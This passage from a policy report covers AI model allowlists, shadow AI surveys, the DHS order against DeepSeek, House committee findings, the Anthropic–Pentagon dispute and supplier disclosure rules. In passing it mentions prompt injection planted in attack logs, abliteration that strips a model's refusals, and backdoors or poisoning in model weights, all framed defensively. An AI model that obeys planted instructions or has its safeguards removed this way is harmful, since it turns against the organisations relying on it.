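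Two of the programme's conditions affect how an operator sets up its allowlist. Anthropic generally requires data retention, with exceptions for some organisations, so verified access doesn't keep attack data in-house as a local model does. Customers on the Defense Access tier must also stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, so any whose gateway authenticates with one must change the gateway by then.

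A local model avoids the wait and the provider's conditions, but it can be expensive to keep ready. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so even at four bits each, the weights alone need about 372 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can hold in memory. A small organisation may have to depend on verified access, and should apply before an incident.

### How many people use unapproved tools

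Many employees find that their employer's approved tools don't do what they want. People often call the use of AI tools without an employer's approval "shadow AI". Surveys show that it is common, but their estimates vary widely, and companies that sell security or AI products paid for several of the surveys.

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is more independent than the vendors' surveys, but small. Fortune (2025) reports that it drew on a survey of 153 senior leaders, interviews at 52 organisations and a review of public AI projects. MarketingProfs describes a larger survey of workers by Cybernews, a security news site. Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* covers a survey by the software company 1Password, and HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers one by the computer maker Lenovo.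 Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (Thomson Reuters, 2026) covers government staff.

| Survey | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2025 | 153 senior leaders, plus interviews at 52 organisations | Companies whose staff regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | People who use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 59% |
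| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | People who have used unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff of large organisations in 12 countries | People who use AI without oversight from the IT department | Up to a third |
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Government professionals | People who use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned | 27% |

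MIT's figure is highest because it counts companies, and a company qualifies even if most of its staff use only approved tools. Question wording probably explains part of the gap between the other results. A tool may be unapproved because the employer banned it or because nobody has decided, so someone at a company with no policy could reasonably answer either way.

These surveys measure the use of tools, not models. A developer who changes the model identifier in a script, using the company's own account, might truthfully report using only approved tools. An operator therefore can't use the results to estimate how many requests for unlisted models to expect.

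### Whether tight lists drive use out of sight

The consulting firm KPMG says employees often turn to unapproved AI because it is "faster, easier, and less restrictive" than the official tools. If so, when an operator shortens its list, some people may move from the gateway to personal accounts, where the operator can't see their use, instead of using AI less.

Some survey answers fit this account. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs (Journal of Accountancy). The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company had no approved option (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026). That 63% is a measure of opinion,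 so it doesn't show what employees did after an employer restricted their choice.

Other answers suggest that a longer list wouldn't end unapproved use. In the MIT study, 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, while staff in more than 90% used personal tools. If both figures describe the same companies, fewer than 10% had no personal use, so more than three-quarters of the subscribers still had staff using personal tools. In 1Password's survey, 73% said their employer encouraged experimenting with AI, yet 27% had used unapproved tools.

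Among the Cybernews respondents who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools. The security team may be unaware of this use, but managers who ignore the rules could be the cause as easily as a list that is too short.

None of these results isolates the effect of a tight list. People who use AI heavily may be more likely to find the approved tools inadequate and to try others, however long the list is. A better test would introduce a new list in some teams a few months before the rest and compare the two groups' traffic to unapproved services, though it would miss people who switched to their own phones. It is plausible that a tight list pushes people toward unapproved tools, which is reason enough to give them a quick way to request another model, but the evidence is too weak to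 justify giving up the list.

### An exception approved in advance

An operator can prepare for both problems by approving exceptions, each for a named team and task. Suppose a company's incident response team wants to use GLM-5.2 to analyse attack logs. The company first vets the model as usual, testing it on logs from old incidents. The administrator then adds it to the allowlist for that team only.

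Isolation matters especially for this work because the attacker wrote much of the text the model will read and may have planted instructions in it. GLM-5.2 withstood fewer of CAISI's newly developed attacks of this kind than the closed American models did. The model should therefore work on copies of the logs, on machines with no internet access and no production credentials. OpenAI similarly advises Daybreak customers to isolate the work, monitor the agent's actions, and specify which systems and actions they have authorised.

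The gateway should record every request and response somewhere the team can't edit them. Those records may contain stolen credentials, so they need as much protection as the attack logs.

The exception can stay off until an incident begins, when a duty manager turns it on without waiting for a committee. The gateway turns it off after, say, 14 days unless a named person renews it. The underlying approval keeps its usual expiry date.

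noze recommends naming, in the incident plan, the model to use when the usual one refuses, and testing it before anyone needs it. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, offers security teams a practical guide to hosting such a model. A rehearsal with old logs would show whether the local model can do the work, whether the team can still start it, and how much of the same material a hosted model refuses.

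Other staff need a simpler version of the procedure. The operator might promise an answer within two working days and allow a month's trial with no customer data while full vetting continues. The gateway's record of refused requests shows which unlisted models people have tried to call. If several teams ask for the same model, or one team keeps renewing its exception for a model, the operator should consider vetting that model for the main list.

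## Government bans, procurement rules and the dispute over model origin

A private operator can approve exceptions to its own list, but government agencies and their contractors also have to follow lists that others write. In 2026 the US government excluded a Chinese developer from one set of its systems and an American developer from another. Neither decision was based mainly on the models' test results.

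### The order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a notice about the Chinese company DeepSeek in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Its appendix contains Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, in which Secretary Markwayne Mullin tells civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length.

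The order predates the notice, and by either reported date the ban had existed for months before the public could read it. Bot Mutiny gives the order's release date as 24 July, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places it in July. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

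Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council to review evidence about suppliers and recommend whether to exclude them. According to the official rule on GovInfo, a senior official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the council, and its members come from six other departments and agencies. DHS can act on the council's recommendations for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). An excluded company has limited recourse. The first order under the Act, in 2025, barred the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence contracts.

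The DeepSeek order binds federal civilian agencies but doesn't apply to their national security systems or their most highly classified ones. Congress had already barred the DeepSeek application from national security systems in the intelligence agencies, including systems that contractors run, in a December 2025 law with exceptions for research and national security, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

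An agency can ask for an exception if it has a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and can propose ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. The deadline is unclear. Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", while Johnson reports that agencies must apply 60 days in advance. A 60-day window starting on 24 July closed on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared, while one starting with the notice stays open until 19 December. An agency that received the order in July could have met the earlier date, but a supplier that learned of the ban in October would have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

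DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order covers. Johnson points out that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have also worried US officials. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies but doesn't forbid anyone from using their models. An agency could therefore replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model and still comply with the order, although much of DHS's reasoning about Chinese law would also apply to the replacement.

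Other governments acted sooner and more narrowly. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 and the Czech government banned its public administration from using the company's services that July. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers the same February.

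### Products "developed using" DeepSeek

Besides DeepSeek's own products, the order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase clearly covers a chatbot that forwards users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, and almost certainly covers an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The House Select Committee on China described one such plan in a letter to the Commerce Department, saying Nvidia had proposed to package DeepSeek as a supported product for companies to run on Nvidia hardware.

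A model trained on DeepSeek's answers is harder to classify, because it may contain none of DeepSeek's weights. In 2025 DeepSeek released several such models, which it made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on its own model's output. If a third company fine-tunes one of those, two rounds of training separate the result from DeepSeek's original model.

The words "developed using" could even cover software that contains no language model. The same House letter cites Nvidia's account of using DeepSeek-R1 to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. Under a literal reading, any product containing one of those kernels is a third-party product developed using DeepSeek. The wording doesn't obviously rule out requiring an agency to remove its graphics drivers for that reason, though few people would expect this and the risks DHS lists mostly don't arise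 with such software.

Agencies may not know which of their products are affected. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. An agency that buys a hosted product can't test the weights for a shared origin, so in practice it will have to ask the supplier.

The order also affects how an agency sets up its cloud accounts. AWS grants access to models automatically, so an agency using a region that offers DeepSeek's models would need an explicit rule to deny them, even if nobody at the agency has ever called one.

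PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that, under a standard federal contract clause, a contractor may neither provide a banned product nor use one in performing the contract, and must check a government website for new orders during the work. According to a National Law Review article about the Acronis order, the clause doesn't settle what counts as "use". If a contractor's programmer writes software for a civilian agency with a coding assistant that runs a DeepSeek model, the contractor may have broken the ban on use, and the finished software may itself count as "developed using" DeepSeek.

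DHS could remove most of this doubt by defining the phrase. Until it does, an agency can reasonably ask each supplier whether its product sends data to DeepSeek, contains DeepSeek's weights, or contains a model trained on DeepSeek's output. Suppliers can answer those questions from their own records, but hardly any could say which lines of code a model helped to write.

### China's objection

China's government objects to the motive for the ban. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports statements from two ministries. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory and promised to respond to any action that substantively harms China's interests.

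Analysts whom Zhang interviewed predicted that the ban would raise costs for agencies and contractors, which is plausible, though Zhang gives no estimate. One of the analysts, Ma Jihua, added that Washington can keep Chinese models out of federal agencies but can't contain models that anyone may download.

The ministries' complaint doesn't rebut DHS's argument about data. Insurance Journal reports that DeepSeek's privacy policy provides for storing users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, and DHS argues that Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' systems. The complaint is stronger against the part of the order that covers copies on American machines, because those copies need not send anything to China.

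Politics has also helped DeepSeek. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reports that the White House held back from blacklisting the company to avoid raising tensions. If so, DeepSeek's legal status in the United States reflects diplomacy as well as risk, and so will any allowlist that an operator copies from a government list.

### The House committees' investigation

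The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party make a broader case against Chinese models in their joint report of 20 November 2026. During their seven-month investigation, they requested documents and received briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They also read the companies' internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, researchers and industry.

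The first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Records from three companies support the second part of this finding better than the first, because they can show in detail how a business adopts a model and loses track of its origin, but not how many businesses have done so.

One public figure does suggest wide use of Chinese models. Zhang cites CNBC's report that they have accounted for more than 30% of the tokens US companies use through OpenRouter in every week since 8 February 2026, and as much as 46% in one week. But OpenRouter's customers chose a marketplace with visible prices and easy switching between models, so they probably use cheap models more than companies with direct contracts do. The figure also excludes models that companies run on their own machines, where Chinese open-weight models may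 be even more common.

The committees compare the situation with that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove because renamed copies inside other products are hard to trace.

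This is a good argument for keeping records early, but the comparison is weak in one respect, because network equipment carries live traffic and depends on its maker for updates, while a downloaded model can run for years without contact with its developer. Leaving a Chinese model in place is therefore less dangerous than leaving Chinese equipment in place, unless the weights already contain a fault.

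Some of the committees' evidence concerns misuse by attackers, which an allowlist can't prevent because the attacker chooses the model. The committees describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The committees also warn that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The same concern applies to capable open-weight models from any country, since abliteration (editing a model's weights to suppress refusals) also works on Meta's and Google's models.

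The committees sort their recommendations into five groups, of which "Know What Is Running" bears most directly on allowlists. The recommended AI bill of materials and model-sourcing standard both serve that aim. With a bill of materials from every supplier, an agency could search its products for DeepSeek in an afternoon. The search would still miss a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, unless the standard required suppliers to list their training data sources as well as the base model.

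Another group is headed "Build the American Alternative". It is based on the committees' finding that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with them on both price and performance.

The Business Software Alliance draws a different conclusion from the same facts. It wants Congress to protect access to open-weight models because companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2 December 2026). Many of the software companies it represents stand to gain from cheap models, but the committees' finding about demand supports its claim that companies benefit. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in shows that access to these models can also help with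 security.

The two positions are partly compatible. Congress could require companies to disclose their base models without banning any, which would meet the demand for better tracking and keep the savings. The positions conflict if Congress bans Chinese models outright. If the committees are right that no American open-weight model yet competes on price and performance, a ban would remove much of what the alliance wants to preserve. But lower costs don't fix a specific security fault, so the alliance's case is strongest for models that a company has vetted and runs itself.

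### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain, although Anthropic is an American company that a rule based on national origin would not have affected. The dispute over contract terms began in February, when Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

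Contractors had little formal guidance at first. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised them to list everywhere they used Anthropic's technology, work out which agencies' contracts were involved, and plan for a possible exclusion order. A company that had logged its model calls at a gateway could have made that list quickly.

By June the dispute had affected intelligence work. The news site Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model developed with a focus on cybersecurity.

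The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has since backed the department and left the removal in place. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the judges relied on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law that DHS used against DeepSeek. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

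The department may reasonably avoid a supplier whose terms could restrict a military operation, much as any operator may leave a model off its list because of its licence. But a buyer can usually do that by declining the contract. A supply-chain exclusion goes further, because it also affects what other companies may use in their work for the department. Law360 is concerned that contractors will now be more careful about making disputes with the department public.

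The court was reviewing the department's legal power, so its ruling is weak evidence about whether Claude is safe to use. A team at the NSA could have tested Mythos 5 thoroughly, found nothing wrong, and still lost access to it. A second vetted model from a different company protects an operator against that loss better than further tests of the first.

Other customers lost access to Anthropic's hosted models because of US export controls. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department was lifting the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that users could expect to regain access to both. Operators outside the United States therefore have their own reason to worry about relying on foreign models, since another government can interrupt their access.

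### What suppliers have to disclose

A government can also leave the choice of model to the buyer and require suppliers to disclose more about their models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, introduced a contract clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally.

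Under the clause, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model's output more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. This notice could alert an agency when a hosted model changes but keeps the same name. However, the contractor decides which changes are material, and a supplier that doesn't retest its model after an update may not know that the safeguards have weakened. The government may also run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time.

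According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, the contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, use its best efforts to check its subcontractors, and keep documents that demonstrate compliance. Neither the seven-day notice nor the 72-hour notice would by itself reveal a product's base model, because a base model present from the start is not a change and is usually not a violation.

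GSA treats open models differently according to how much their developers publish. A "fully open model" is one whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all available for inspection. Contractors don't have to pass requirements about origin or foreign control down to suppliers of such models. The exemption doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights without the training code and data. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can't search training data for poison unless the developer publishes the data. Most of the Chinese models in this dispute are open-weight at best.

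Bruce Andrews of Nvidia objected to an earlier draft, arguing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells the hardware on which companies run open-weight models. GSA moved some way towards his view in the final clause, which binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it will work in practice.

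Complying with either the GSA clause or the DeepSeek order doesn't guarantee compliance with the other. A company that uses a DeepSeek-based tool only on its own systems may fall outside the GSA clause, but it may still violate the order's ban on use if it uses the tool to perform a federal contract.

The European Union's AI Act imposes disclosure duties on model developers wherever they are based. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers that release a model under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.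 A European company that builds on a free Chinese or American open-weight model may therefore receive less documentation than one that builds on a closed model.

Someone who modifies a model can also take on these duties. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a company that uses more than 10²⁴ to modify it has to document its own changes.

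Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. Heavy retraining might reach the threshold and create a duty to document the change, even if it leaves the model's refusals intact. Abliteration removes nearly all of a model's refusals but uses a tiny fraction of that computing power, so it would normally create no such duty.

Another limit of the Act is that the developer only has to give the documentation to companies that integrate the model and, on request, to regulators. A business that buys a finished coding assistant usually has no right to see it, so the buyer has to ask about the base model in its own contract.

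### Whether origin is a fair proxy for risk

DHS's reasons for the order apply to some uses of DeepSeek and not to others.

| Risk cited by DHS | DeepSeek's hosted service | DeepSeek's weights on the operator's machines | An American product built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reach servers in China | Yes | No, if the machines can't send data out | Only if the product calls DeepSeek's service |
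| DeepSeek collects account details and tracks users | Yes | No account needed | The American supplier may collect them instead |
| Flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app | Yes, for people who use the app | No | No, though the product may have flaws of its own |
| Malware or security faults in the model | Possible, and the customer can't inspect the files | Possible, but the operator can scan and test | Possible, and the customer depends on the supplier's checks |

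For the hosted service, origin is a fair proxy for the risk to users' data. The provider's home country determines which government can demand the data, and testing the model's answers can't show what the provider does with a prompt. But an American-made model on a server in China would raise the same concern, so the rule should depend on where the provider operates and whose laws bind it rather than who trained the model. Johnson notes that some of Mullin's points about privacy and mass data collection could apply to American models too. Those points are reasons for care with any hosted service, and the Chinese state's wide access to data is an added problem for services based there.

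When an operator runs the weights on its own machines, the argument about data largely no longer applies, but the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could still have planted something in the model before release. DHS writes that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The committees add that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This is their best argument for considering origin at all, because if tests can't rule out such differences, the maker's incentives are relevant evidence.

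However, they are weak evidence about any particular model. Outsiders can also plant a backdoor in a model from any country by publishing poisoned documents that its developer collects by accident. A model's origin may change the probability of a hidden fault, but the operator controls how much damage a fault can do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model from a distrusted country has a 4% chance of a harmful hidden fault and the alternative has a 1% chance. If the model summarises letters that staff check, a fault might cost $10,000, so choosing the foreign model adds 3% × $10,000 = $300 to the expected loss. If the model is an agent with access to payments, a fault might cost $10 million, and choosing the foreign model adds $300,000. An operator that saves $20,000 a year by using the foreign model should accept it for the letters and refuse it for the payments. Nobody knows the real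 probabilities, but the example shows why a rule on origin is easier to defend for agents than for isolated summaries.

When tests reveal a difference between models, as CAISI's hijacking tests did, an operator can use the result directly, which is fairer than inferring a weakness from where the developer is based.

Origin is least reliable as a proxy for risk when a domestic product is built on foreign weights. A rule based only on the seller's origin would have allowed Cursor's Composer 2, whose launch post didn't mention its Chinese base model. Customers also know less about such a product than an operator that downloads the same weights, because they can't check the files or confirm where the supplier runs them. Buying from an American company resolves concerns about who receives the data only if that company doesn't pass it on.

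The DHS order avoids this gap by covering third-party products, but it depends on records that many suppliers don't yet keep. Once a supplier names the base model and the company and country that host it, an operator can tell whether the product is a hosted foreign service or a local copy and treat it accordingly.

Governments also object to how some Chinese companies made their models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, argues that models made this way can lack the safeguards of the originals. An operator can test for missing safeguards. The alleged copying is also a reason for a government not to reward a company, but this applies more to paid services than to free weights, which may earn the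 developer nothing.

The order applies the same ban to the hosted service, the local copy and the domestic product. For a government with hundreds of agencies of varying skill, one simple rule may be easier to enforce than three careful ones, and a wrong judgement about where data goes could expose many people. The exception process can still take the differences between these uses into account. An agency that wants to run DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine, for work that no other model does as well, can explain those safeguards to CISA, but it would also have to show that the work is important enough.
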